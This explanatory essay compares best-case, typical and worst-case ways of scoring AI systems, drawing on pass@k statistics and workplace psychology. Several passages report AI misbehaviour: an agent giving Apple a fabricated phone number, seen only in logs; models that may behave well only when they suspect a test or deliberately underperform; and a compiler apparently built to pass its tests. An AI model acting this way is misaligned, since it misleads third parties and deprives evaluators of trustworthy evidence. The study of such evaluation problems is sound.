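# Should AI capability be judged by worst-case failures, typical outputs or best-case elicitation?

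## Three ways to sum up what a system can do

Capability evaluations test which kinds of task an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, known as a benchmark, mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and turn the marks into a score. People use these scores to support capability claims, which are statements that a system can or cannot do a kind of task. But the same attempts can produce different scores, because an evaluator can report the system's best result, its usual result, or how often and how badly it fails. Psychologists make a related distinction between maximum and typical performance when they test people.

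A dispute from November 2026 shows how much these summaries can differ. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new model for users' hardest projects. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test using unfamiliar games, and OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". But early testers were scathing. According to *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the tester Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst model launch ever, and Matt Shumer, a former chief executive of the AI company HyperWrite, called it basically unusable. Browne had set Astra to work on a project to rewrite the programming language TypeScript in another language, Rust, and it ran for seven days without making any improvements.

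Both results can be true of the same system. Browne more or less said so, granting that Astra catches problems other models miss and occasionally finds an excellent new solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the launch, credited the model with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, added that it is highly useful to people who can arrange the work so that wisdom isn't needed. Whether it can do hard projects therefore depends on which projects, who set them up, and how many tries count.

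### Success as a probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed this randomness by having models always take the most likely token. Repeated runs of the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because the systems that run the models aren't perfectly repeatable. Rewording a question without changing its meaning also changes the results, usually by more.

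A system's success probability on a task is the chance that it succeeds on one attempt. A single success shows that this probability is above zero, and a single failure shows that it is below one. Many arguments about AI consist of one side citing a success and the other citing a failure.

The probability also depends on the configuration, which is everything the tester fixes before the run: the model version, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the reasoning budget (how much computation the model may use before it answers). The configuration includes any scaffold, often called a harness, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. A score means little without its configuration, because the same model can score very differently in different setups. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, has a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes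 it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with that harness for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model in the dispute. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with a different setup, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher number.

Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can, through better prompts or tools, more computation, or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a system's score on a given test and the score it would get with better elicitation. If the adapter counts as better elicitation, GPT-6 Astra's gap on the standard test was at least 37 points. Whether this kind of work uncovers an ability or adds one is disputed, and the question can't be settled from the scores alone.

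### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Once each task has a probability, evaluators need a way to boil many of them down to one score. They mostly use three.

- **pass@1** is the average share of tasks the system solves on a single attempt. For one task with success probability p, it is simply p.
- **pass@k** is the share of tasks the system solves at least once in k attempts. The chance of failing every time is (1 − p)^k, so for one task pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Faghih and colleagues trace the measure to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code.
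- **pass^k** is the share of tasks the system solves on every one of k attempts. For one task it is p^k. It goes back to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Shunyu Yao and colleagues for agents that deal with customers.

A benchmark score averages these quantities over all the tasks. An evaluator has to apply the formula to each task before averaging, because putting the average p into the formula usually gives the wrong answer.

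Suppose Model A always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the other 30%, while Model B has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass@1 of 70%, so a leaderboard that lists only pass@1 would show a tie. Their scores would differ if each model were given several attempts per task.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
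| Model B | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% | almost 100% | 0.08% |

B is far better if a test suite catches every wrong answer and retrying is easy. It needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts per task on average and eventually solves everything, while A never solves the other 30%. If nobody checks the answers and each task has to come out right day after day, A is better, provided its user knows which 70% to give it. Faghih and colleagues likewise treat success at least once as the relevant quantity when failures are easy to detect and retry, and success every time when failures may go unnoticed or feed straight into later steps.

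With two attempts per task, B's gain in solving tasks at least once exactly equals its loss in solving them both times. If p is the chance of solving a task on each attempt, the two rates add up to 1 − (1 − p)² + p² = 2p. A scores 70% on both measures and B scores 91% and 49%, so each model's total is 140%. The same trade-off holds for any models with the same average success rate.

Real models show the same reversal. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average success differed by two points or less. They counted five different wordings of each question as five attempts. In 53% of the pairs, the model that scored higher on answering at least one wording correctly scored lower on answering all five correctly. The largest reversal was between two versions of Meta's small Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their averages were within 0.1 points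 of each other, but Llama 3 scored 10.0 points higher than the other version on all five and 9.3 points lower on at least one.

### Where real systems fall between A and B

No real system is purely A or purely B, and the gap between the measures gives a rough idea of the mix. The best data come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 507 business tasks such as changing a booking, processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Each model dealt with a simulated customer and a working set of databases. A program then checked the final state of the records, and a task counted as a success only if every check passed. An agent that made the right refund but also altered the wrong customer's record failed. The researchers ran every task 20 times and reset the databases each time. The reset matters because the formulas above assume independent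 attempts, which a user doesn't get by typing "try again" into the same conversation.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, had a pass@1 of 51.7%, a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. It attempted each task exactly 20 times, so these figures mean that it solved about 11% of the tasks every time and never solved another 11% or so. It solved the remaining 78% only some of the time, which makes it fairly close to B.

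Claude Opus 5 led the field on pass@1 with 66.5%, and its pass^20 was 47.53%. Li and colleagues reasonably call this a steep drop, but it would be far steeper if Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task. It would then solve only about 0.03% of tasks 20 times in a row. Much of its success, like A's, therefore comes from tasks it has more or less mastered.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work with three attempts per task, gives a smaller-scale example of something close to a pure A. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equals its pass@3, so it must have solved each task either all three times or never. Three attempts is a small sample, though, and some of those tasks might show mixed results over ten attempts.

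An evaluator can't observe p directly, only a count of successes. When the sample is small, putting the observed success rate into the formulas gives estimates that are, on average, too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. The usual remedy is to count subsets of k attempts. Suppose a system succeeds on three of five attempts and k = 2. Five attempts contain ten possible pairs. Nine of the pairs include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%, and three consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. Using the observed rate of 60% would have given 84% and 36%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the general formula for pass@k, which for C successes in N attempts is one minus the ratio of the number of ways to choose k attempts from the N − C failures to the number of ways to choose k attempts from all N.

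### Ceiling and floor

Evaluators often speak of a system's ceiling and its floor. The ceiling is what it can do at least once under good conditions, and the floor is what it does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%.

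pass@k and pass^k are the usual measures of ceiling and floor, and *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, goes so far as to label pass@3 "capability" and pass^3 "reliability". The labels are handy and a bit too strong. Both numbers move with k, as model B's do in the table, so neither means anything until the evaluator states k. Both also hold for one configuration only. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass@k as an optimistic bound on what a model can do, but a better scaffold can lift a system above it, and so can training: *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* warns that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds performance after further training. What pass@k measures is the ceiling of a setup. Finding the ceiling of the model underneath takes elicitation, and nobody can be certain of having done enough of it.

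A change in setup that improves one measure may do little for another. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models with two scaffolds on 17 problems in engineering simulation, with five runs each. Which scaffold looked better depended on both the model and the measure. In some cases, a higher chance of occasional success came with no gain in consistency.

### What "worst case" can mean

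A system's worst case is harder to establish than its best case. One success proves that the system can succeed, but it could still fail after any number of successes. A system that fails 3% of the time has about a 54% chance of getting through 20 attempts without a failure (0.97^20). Those 20 attempts also test only one input, and the number of possible inputs has no practical limit. Computer scientists can sometimes prove an algorithm's worst case, but testing can't establish the worst case over all inputs for a language model that accepts any text.

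When people talk about an AI system's worst case, they often mean only the failures someone happened to observe, either in a test with a known number of attempts or in a screenshot with an unknown one. Some researchers mean failures under varied wording. They rephrase a question several ways and count it as solved only if the model succeeds on every version. Faghih and colleagues call a question "reliable" only in the sense that the model passed every wording they tried. A question would lose that label if the model failed a new wording, and passing further wordings would not restore it.

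In safety discussions, "worst case" tends to mean the severity of the worst harm anyone has seen. Pass^k doesn't measure severity, because it counts every failure the same. Browne's complaints about Astra include a run that stopped after two hours to ask which of two obscurely named video files it should write to, and another that focused on making a compiler smaller and left it 56% slower. Pass^k counts each as one failure, even though a stalled run wastes an afternoon while a slower compiler, if nobody notices, goes out to everyone who uses it.

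### The three standards

By the best-case standard, a system can do a task if good elicitation gets it to succeed at least once. This standard suits decisions about what to prepare for, and work where someone can check the results and discard the failures. By the typical-output standard, a system is as capable as its average single attempt under ordinary conditions, which a buyer needs to know to estimate how much useful work it will do. By the worst-case standard, a system can do a task only if it has succeeded in every test, or at least has never failed in a way that does serious harm. This standard suits decisions about whether to let the system act unsupervised.

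## Maximum and typical performance in the testing of people

Psychologists were separating people's best performance from their usual performance decades before language models existed. Lee Cronbach's textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing*, first published in 1949, divides tests into two kinds. In a test of maximum performance, such as an intelligence test, the tester encourages people to score as high as they can. A test of typical performance, such as a questionnaire about personality or interests, measures what a person usually does. In the 1960 edition, quoted in Klehe and Latham's *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (2008), Cronbach wrote that typical tests investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". His example was courtesy. Most applicants can be polite during an interview, but an employer needs to know whether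 they stay polite on an ordinary working day.

Both kinds of test measure performance, so the distinction between them differs from the one linguists draw between performance and competence, the underlying ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the linguists' distinction to language models.

### The supermarket cashiers

Cronbach used the distinction between maximum and typical performance to classify tests. In 1988 the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied it to job performance, using two groups of supermarket cashiers (635 and 735 people) from 12 chains. They measured typical performance by the average number of items each cashier scanned and the number of voids, or cancelled entries, per shift. They measured maximum performance by the cashiers' speed and accuracy in several timed sessions.

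The cashiers' performance in timed sessions (the maximum measures) was only weakly correlated with their performance on ordinary shifts (the typical measures). (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.) An ordinary shift therefore did not seem to be just a slower version of a timed session. Supervisors' ratings of the cashiers were closer to the maximum measures than to the typical ones. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), suggest that this is because people work harder when the boss is looking.

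Sackett and colleagues set three conditions for a measure of maximum performance. People must know that someone is evaluating them, they must accept an instruction to do their best, and the test must be short enough for them to stay focused. Typical performance is what people do over a long period when they aren't thinking about evaluation and nobody has asked for a special effort. The researchers treated these as two ends of a scale, so a situation can be called maximum or typical only by comparison with another.

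The theory behind the conditions is that performance depends on both ability and motivation. Suppose one cashier can scan 30 items a minute but usually works at 60% effort, while another can scan 24 and usually works at 90%. On an ordinary shift the second cashier is faster, at 21.6 items a minute against 18. In a timed session both work at full effort, and the first is faster, at 30 against 24. A short test under observation raises everyone's effort, so the remaining differences in performance should mostly reflect ability. Tests of ability should therefore predict maximum performance better, and measures of motivation should predict typical performance better.

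### Whether the data bear this out

Klehe and Anderson tested the theory directly. They had 138 students look up prices on the websites of two hardware retailers for an hour and a half. Each student sat alone at a computer with games and open internet access, and software recorded everything they did. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in and watched them for five minutes. If students asked why, the experimenter said something about checking how they were doing. Eight other students had quit early because they found the task too strenuous or too boring, which suggests it was a fair imitation of dull office work.

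| | Alone, first period | Watched | Alone, second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of time on task with output | .59 | .41 | .55 |
| Correlation of efficient searching with output | .45 | .60 | .40 |
| Correlation of knowledge with output | .33 | .50 | .25 |

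As the theory predicts, students' performance under observation correlated less with effort and more with skill and knowledge. But when Klehe and Anderson analysed all the predictors together, time on task remained about as important as knowledge, even in the five minutes of observation. The students worked harder while they were being watched, but they searched slightly less efficiently than they did afterwards, perhaps because the experimenter distracted them or made them nervous. So even a person's "maximum" performance can fall short of what that person is able to do.

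Klehe and Latham measured the teamwork of 167 business students in two ways. For maximum performance, they used teammates' ratings from a five-day project, in which the students knew that they were being rated and that the ratings counted towards their grade. Different classmates rated the students' typical performance on the same scale, after working with them in study groups for four months. The students hadn't known that these ratings were coming.

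The researchers predicted the ratings from two tests of ability (knowledge of teamwork and judgement about practical situations) and two interviews meant to capture motivation. A statistical model estimated the separate contributions of ability and motivation. For typical performance, ability had a weight of .29 and motivation .33. For maximum performance, ability had a weight of .65 and motivation added nothing detectable. The weights are in standard deviations, so a student one standard deviation higher in ability would, other things equal, score about two thirds of a standard deviation higher on maximum performance.

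Some of the details support the theory less well than the main results do. Only 79 of the students gave interviews, so the motivation figures rest on fewer than half of them. General mental ability, measured by scores on the business school admission test, had a correlation of .20 with typical performance and only .12 with maximum performance, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that students differ less from one another when everyone is trying hard, but the difference in spread was too small to be statistically significant. Klehe and Latham add that several earlier studies had also failed to find this difference, and that some had results in the opposite direction.

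Other studies also find that ability is more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance, though the difference is sometimes small. According to Klehe and Anderson, another study of supermarket cashiers, by DuBois and colleagues in 1993, found that general mental ability predicted maximum speed only slightly better than typical speed. The broadest evidence comes from *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* (Beus and Whitman, 2012), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which confirmed this pattern. It found the same for openness to experience, a personality trait, which doesn't fit a simple division in which ability explains maximum performance and personality explains typical performance.

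Beus and Whitman put the correlation between typical and maximum performance at .42. If both are normally distributed, the worker with the better maximum performance in a randomly chosen pair also has the better typical performance about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A person's best work is therefore some evidence of their usual work, but not strong evidence.

Bad measurement may partly explain the weak correlations in individual studies, because random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. If the true correlation is .70 and only half of the variation in each measure reflects real differences between people, the observed correlation will be about .35. Klehe and Latham found .34, and since different classmates supplied the two ratings, disagreement between raters probably lowered the correlation somewhat. Sackett complained in 2007 that few studies had compared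 the two kinds of performance fairly, with the same kind of task, at the same time, and with reliable measures of both.

AI evaluators can compare maximum and typical performance much more easily than employers, who can't erase a worker's memory of earlier trials or recreate the same working day. Evaluators can give a model the same tasks under both sets of conditions, score the answers in the same way, and repeat the process until the random error is small.

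### Effort, awareness and time in AI systems

A model's reasoning budget is the counterpart of a person's effort, and raising it often improves the answer. The user or developer sets the budget, and it stays where they set it, whereas the students in the price-search experiment put in more effort when someone came into the room and kept it up only for about as long as the visit lasted. A cashier can't keep up the pace of a timed session all year, but a company can run a model on its highest setting every day if the results justify the bill. Part of the gap between typical and maximum performance in AI therefore comes from price and default settings, and a user can close that part by changing the setting and paying more.

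However, more computation doesn't always mean more useful effort. Theo Browne's seven-day run of GPT-6.2 Astra used plenty of computation and made no improvements. A large compute budget removes one possible reason for failure, but a poor plan or scaffold can still waste it.

The condition that people know about the test also has a counterpart, since recent models often say they suspect they are being tested. This need not be a problem for a test of ability. Sackett and colleagues wanted people to know because knowing made them try. But their method assumes that the person wants to do well, so it would fail if a model deliberately underperformed. Suspicion is a bigger problem for tests of typical behaviour. A tester checking whether a model respects limits on its access, for example, is in the same position as Cronbach's employer judging courtesy at an interview, because good behaviour in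 what the model recognises as a test is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

Measuring typical performance also requires typical conditions, which are harder to define for a model than for a cashier. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave language models psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English. The models' answers differed between the two languages, as did how often they gave no scorable answer, and the size of these differences varied by model. A business student's performance can be averaged over one study group and one term, but a model may have millions of users who write in different languages and want different things. Its "typical" performance therefore depends on whose requests the evaluator samples.

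The condition that the test be short hardly applies to AI models. It exists because people get tired and bored, whereas evaluators often get a model's best result by running it for longer. Even for people, the condition may matter less than Sackett and colleagues supposed. Beus and Whitman checked three factors related to how long performance was measured, and none made a meaningful difference to the correlation between maximum and typical performance.

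### Best conditions and lucky attempts

A more basic difference is in what counts as someone's best. Sackett later described maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand, using basketball free throws as an example. Sackett expected to make about seven out of ten when concentrating. Ten in a row would be a hot streak and wouldn't show that Sackett's maximum was ten out of ten.

pass@k counts hot streaks. A player who makes 70% of free throws has only a 2.8% chance of making any particular set of ten, but after 25 sets the chance of at least one perfect set is about 51%. Any task with a success probability above zero behaves the same way, which is how Qwen3.8-27B could solve so many more of Li and colleagues' business tasks in 20 attempts than in one, with no change to the model or its setup. A person's maximum levels off once the person is trying as hard as possible. A model's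 best result has no such natural stopping point short of the tasks it can never solve.

The psychologists Klehe and Latham criticise studies that measured maximum performance by taking the highest value people reached under typical conditions. In their own study, they changed the conditions and then took an average. "Best" can therefore refer to the test conditions or to the choice of attempt, and either can change without the other.

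| | Average of single attempts | Best of many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary conditions** | Typical performance in psychology; pass@1 with default settings | pass@k with default settings |
| **Best conditions** | Maximum performance in psychology; pass@1 after good elicitation | pass@k after good elicitation |

The closest match to a person's maximum performance is thus a model's pass@1 in the best configuration anyone has found. An evaluator who reports pass@20 with default settings as the model's maximum has changed the number of attempts but not the conditions.

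Sackett's rule against luck makes sense for free throws, because a lucky streak doesn't help in the next game. It makes less sense for work that only has to succeed once. If a system finds a correct proof on its 900th attempt and a proof checker picks it out, the proof is as good as one found on the first attempt. The rule fits jobs that have to go right when they come up, where one success in 20 attempts is not enough. Fire-fighting is such a job, and Klehe and Latham mention fire-fighters as people whose maximum performance matters.

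*Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models in Italian, comes close to the psychologists' method, though the parallel may be accidental. It tests each model with several wordings of the prompt for each task. The model's "maximum performance" is its score with the best prompt, and the benchmark also reports the model's average over the prompts and a combined score. Each prompt is used for all the questions in the task, so a model can't get a high maximum by being lucky with a different prompt on each question.

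The highest of several noisy scores still tends to be too high, because it partly reflects luck. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting any question right, whichever prompt it receives. If an evaluator tries ten prompts on 100 questions, and all the answers are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 77% on average, although it's no better than the others. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes this error. The same precaution applies to any search for the best scaffold or reasoning budget.

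### Correlations across people and across models

A correlation describes a particular population, and AI models are very different from cashiers or business students. An evaluator therefore can't use the figure of .42 to say how far a model's best results predict its ordinary ones.

Employers and universities have already screened out most of the people who would do badly, and studying such a narrow group makes a correlation look weaker. If the spread in maximum performance were three times as wide, and everything else about its relationship with typical performance stayed the same, a correlation of .42 would become about .81. AI models range very widely, from small ones that run on a phone to the strongest systems, so across all of them the best and usual results would probably correlate strongly. Among models of similar strength, which a buyer is likely to be choosing between, the two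 measures can differ in which model they favor. In more than half of Faghih and colleagues' closely matched pairs, the model that succeeded more often on at least one wording succeeded less often on all five.

Models also aren't as independent of one another as people are. Many are versions of the same system, and developers often train on similar data, so twenty models from four families may provide little more information than four models would. Even with a reliable correlation across models, an evaluator wouldn't know how doubling one model's budget affects it without testing that model at both budgets.

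Klehe and Latham cite an argument by the psychologist John Campbell that employers may predict job performance badly because they hire on tests of maximum performance but get typical performance on the job. A company that picks a model from its headline score can make the same mistake. OpenAI highlighted the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Customers might not see results that match either score, but those without the special setup have little reason to expect the higher one.

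### No worst case

Psychology's distinction between maximum and typical performance leaves out worst-case failure. Typical performance is an average over weeks or months, and an average can hide a rare disaster. A cashier who makes one small error on every shift could have as many voids over a year as one who makes hardly any until a single catastrophic afternoon. A measure of "minimum" performance doesn't necessarily fill this gap. *Evalita-LLM* defines minimum performance as the lowest score that any of the models gets with a given prompt, which helps in choosing prompts but doesn't show how badly a particular model can fail. The habit of judging a system by its failures comes from safety engineering, where one failure can matter more than a year of normal operation.

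## The case for judging by the best result that can be drawn out

One success is enough to refute the claim that AI systems can't do a certain kind of task. People who judge systems by their best results start from this logical point. They also have practical reasons, since an ability can be dangerous even if only a determined user can bring it out, and a feat that is very expensive today may soon be cheap.

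### One success against "it can't be done"

Mathematics has the clearest cases, because a computer can check a proof. For example, an AI system might settle a conjecture that mathematicians have worked on for decades and write its proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

The proof would be just as valid if the AI had failed 10,000 times first, and anyone who had said that AI couldn't settle a major open question in mathematics would be just as wrong. An average score would hide this success. On a benchmark made up of that one problem, the system's pass@1 would be about 0.01%, which would round to zero on most leaderboards.

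But Lean checks only the theorem, and capability claims usually include more than that. Whether an AI found a proof without help depends on who did what, which the proof doesn't record. The people who ran the system have to supply that information.

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but no number of failures can prove that it can't, because a better prompt or another thousand attempts might still succeed.

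### What a determined user could get

This asymmetry matters most for harmful tasks. Suppose a model gives working help with a cyberattack on one attempt in 1,000. A typical user will probably never see it succeed, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker could improve those odds with better prompts and tools, or by training the model further if they have a copy of it.

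METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, built its 2024 guidelines for evaluators around this kind of user. It wanted a score to represent everything a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. Thieves, users of an openly released model and a developer's own staff can all modify a model, and if a company deploys it widely, many people will try different ways to get more out of it. METR also worried that a developer might adjust a model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability. Evaluators who work hard to raise the score make it harder to hide ability in this way.

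Evaluators can't try every elicitation method, so METR advised them to do some basic elicitation and then ask whether more of it would easily fix each remaining failure. If a model refused on ethical grounds, or a bug had cut off its instructions, evaluators were to fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical concept, they were to try to fix the weakness using a separate set of practice tasks. Any failures of this kind that remained on the real test counted as failures. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and hadn't yet run a full evaluation using them.

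Counting a failed run as a success goes well beyond the argument from mathematics. The evaluator credits the model with something nobody has seen it do, because someone else could probably get it to do it. That is a sensible precaution when the task is an attack, but it would make little sense when choosing a model to process refunds.

Leading developers have since made upper bounds part of their safety policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing a model partly by arguing that the risk it poses is below some limit. A low score supports that argument only if the evaluators made a serious effort to raise it. A further problem by early 2026 was that strong models were passing the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out evaluations that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of risk in earlier models. The company fell back on asking 16 of its researchers whether the model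 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, and they said no.

### Early warning

Best results are also useful to people who aren't thinking about attackers. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes testing what language models can "just barely achieve today" to prepare for what they will do reliably later. Carlini had a series of Claude models write a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the kernel of the Linux operating system.

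None of these compilers was good enough to replace the ones programmers already use. Someone who checked only whether the models could write a production-quality compiler would have answered "no" each time and missed the progress.

Unlike the argument from mathematics, the argument from early warning depends on a forecast that a rare or expensive success will become common or cheap. The success alone doesn't show how soon that might happen. The forecast is safest when most of the cost is computation that a better model or scaffold could save. It is weaker when the result depended on weeks of an expert's time, because a cheaper model doesn't reduce the cost of that time.

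### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test designed for early warning. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. They help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they study logs of its actions instead of relying on a single score.

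Measuring average performance and measuring upper-bound performance call for different experiments. An average takes many runs. Carlini's compiler cost almost $20,000, so a hundred runs would cost about $2 million. Benchmark designers therefore keep tasks short and budgets small, and an agent that runs into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, fails because nobody is there to help. To learn whether something is possible at all, researchers can spend the same money on a few runs with larger budgets.

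Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can also overestimate AI. A task specified precisely enough to be graded automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so a model can do well on the benchmark and badly on similar work elsewhere.

For their first experiment, the researchers had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the code than in the bureaucracy, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and a review by Apple. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac and its own email, GitHub and developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50.

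The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put the privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost about $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied, which the researchers had set the agent to do every five minutes.

The agent made two notable errors. It lost track of login details the researchers had already provided, and a person had to step in. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number from a range reserved for fiction, and the researchers discovered this only when they reviewed the logs. People stepped in four other times, either because of Apple's rules, such as one that stops software from approving certain security prompts, or because the scaffold crashed. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing,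 and its store page has a badly formatted screenshot.

The researchers told the agent that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They reasoned that the agent couldn't fake the ability just because it knew about the test, since the app either appears in the store or doesn't. They also suspect that the instruction encouraged the agent to invent a phone number when it should have asked for one.

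As an early warning, the cost breakdown matters more than the total, because a spammer wouldn't need to check for replies every five minutes. At $25 each, a thousand submissions would cost about $25,000, plus a little for monitoring. The monitoring cost also fell during the run, from $35 an hour to $3, after the agent began handing the checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files. Kapoor and colleagues notified Apple four weeks before they published their results.

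### What the compiler and the browser were supposed to show

Carlini's compiler divided readers. Sixteen copies of Claude worked in parallel for two weeks and wrote 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. But the first complaint on the project's public issue tracker was that it couldn't compile "hello world", the program that beginners write first. The programs it produced also ran more slowly than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.

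Kapoor and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about what the experiment measured. The experiment gave strong evidence that agents can work productively on a well-specified project for weeks, but much weaker evidence that they can write software fit for everyday use. Enthusiasts compared the compiler with what AI could do before, while critics compared it with what a good compiler engineer would have written.

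Carlini's post describes the project as a capability benchmark and lists most of the compiler's serious defects, including that it can't yet replace a real compiler. But the post doesn't specify which capability a success would establish. A reader who sees "AI writes a C compiler" can easily take it to mean a compiler people would want to use.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang, called the AI-written compiler a milestone because the AI had kept a large system coherent across many parts. Lattner also judged that several design choices were aimed at passing the tests and that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond them, and likened it to what a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. Both judgements fit the evidence, because the praise is for sustained engineering work and the criticism is of the product's quality.

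A month earlier, a web browser called FastRender had caused a similar argument. Wilson Lin, an engineer at the coding company Cursor, had used a swarm of agents, with about 2,000 running at once at its peak, to write more than a million lines of code. Some people who downloaded the project couldn't get it to build, and one reported 32 errors. Lin said in an interview published the week after Cursor's announcement that the company had never intended the browser to be usable (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). He said the aim was to see how large groups of agents work together, and that a browser was a good test because it is huge, well specified and easy to inspect by eye.

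That aim explains some choices that would be indefensible in a commercial browser. Lin let agents submit code containing small errors, because requiring every change to work perfectly would have delayed all the others. The error rate stayed stable and the project moved quickly. This was a reasonable compromise for studying coordination, though it could look like failure to someone trying to install the program on the wrong day. At the time of the interview, FastRender could display Wikipedia and CNN, slowly and with JavaScript switched off.

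The phrase "from scratch" also meant different things to different people. Lin's agents used existing code for some tasks, including a library that handles much of the page layout. Lin had never told them how much to write themselves. A reader who wanted to know whether AI could write a complete browser engine would count the existing code as a serious shortcut, but it has little bearing on whether thousands of agents can share a codebase.

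### One run, a chosen task and human help

All three projects can be criticized as samples of one. One success is enough to show that an agent can publish an app, but not to estimate how often an agent would succeed, since an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and one that succeeds once in ten can both succeed on the first try. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and add that such tests can't rank models, because the difference between two runs of the same model may be larger than the difference between two models. Where researchers can afford more runs, they recommend also reporting pass@k or the success rate per dollar.

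Researchers might also choose tasks they expect to work, or try several and publish the best. Unreported attempts are a problem for any claim about how often a system succeeds. In this case the researchers disclosed two dry runs, both of which stopped before submission. Apple published the app, so the success stands whatever else they might have tried. But choosing tasks this way limits how far anyone should generalise, because an agent that can handle Apple's forms may fail at a planning application.

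*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, reports a failure. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had completed all the engineering without help, but they tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early, and never fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours.

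This shows that open-world evaluations can end in failure, but it is weaker evidence of a ceiling on what the models can do. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model credits unspent, so the runs don't show what the full budget could have achieved. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same problems, which makes a faulty scaffold a less likely explanation. Still, two questions and three runs can't rule out that another setup would have worked, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

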